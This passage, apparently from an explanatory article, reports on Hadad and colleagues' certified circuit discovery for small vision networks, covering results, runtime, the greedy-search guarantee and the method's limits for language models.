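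| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits all passed by construction, and they were about the same size as the others. So the ordinary searches often kept the wrong components, rather than too few, because they had tested only one replacement value. Certification was thousands of times slower than those searches, which took less than a second on average, and tens of thousands of times slower on CIFAR-10.

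Certification can also help when components are excluded one at a time. Adding a component to a circuit can make it less faithful, for example by restoring only one of two components that cancel each other out. In the XOR network, a circuit of v1, v2 and v3 fails if any one of them is removed, yet removing v2 and v3 together leaves a perfect circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the certificate covers both the inputs and the replacements, the replacement region includes the input region, and the components' possible values can occur in any combination. Under those conditions, a greedy search ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed.

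The guarantee holds only within the chosen region. For images, the region is a small neighbourhood around each example, in which every pixel may change slightly. Text has no obvious equivalent, because changing "John" to "Susan" moves the embedding a long way, and a region large enough to include both names would also include many vectors that correspond to no word. A certificate for one template would not apply to another unless the region covered both.

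Hadad and colleagues tested only small vision networks, and they excluded neurons or image filters instead of attention heads. They acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. For language models, testing every prompt in a small set is currently the more realistic way to make a claim about every input in scope.
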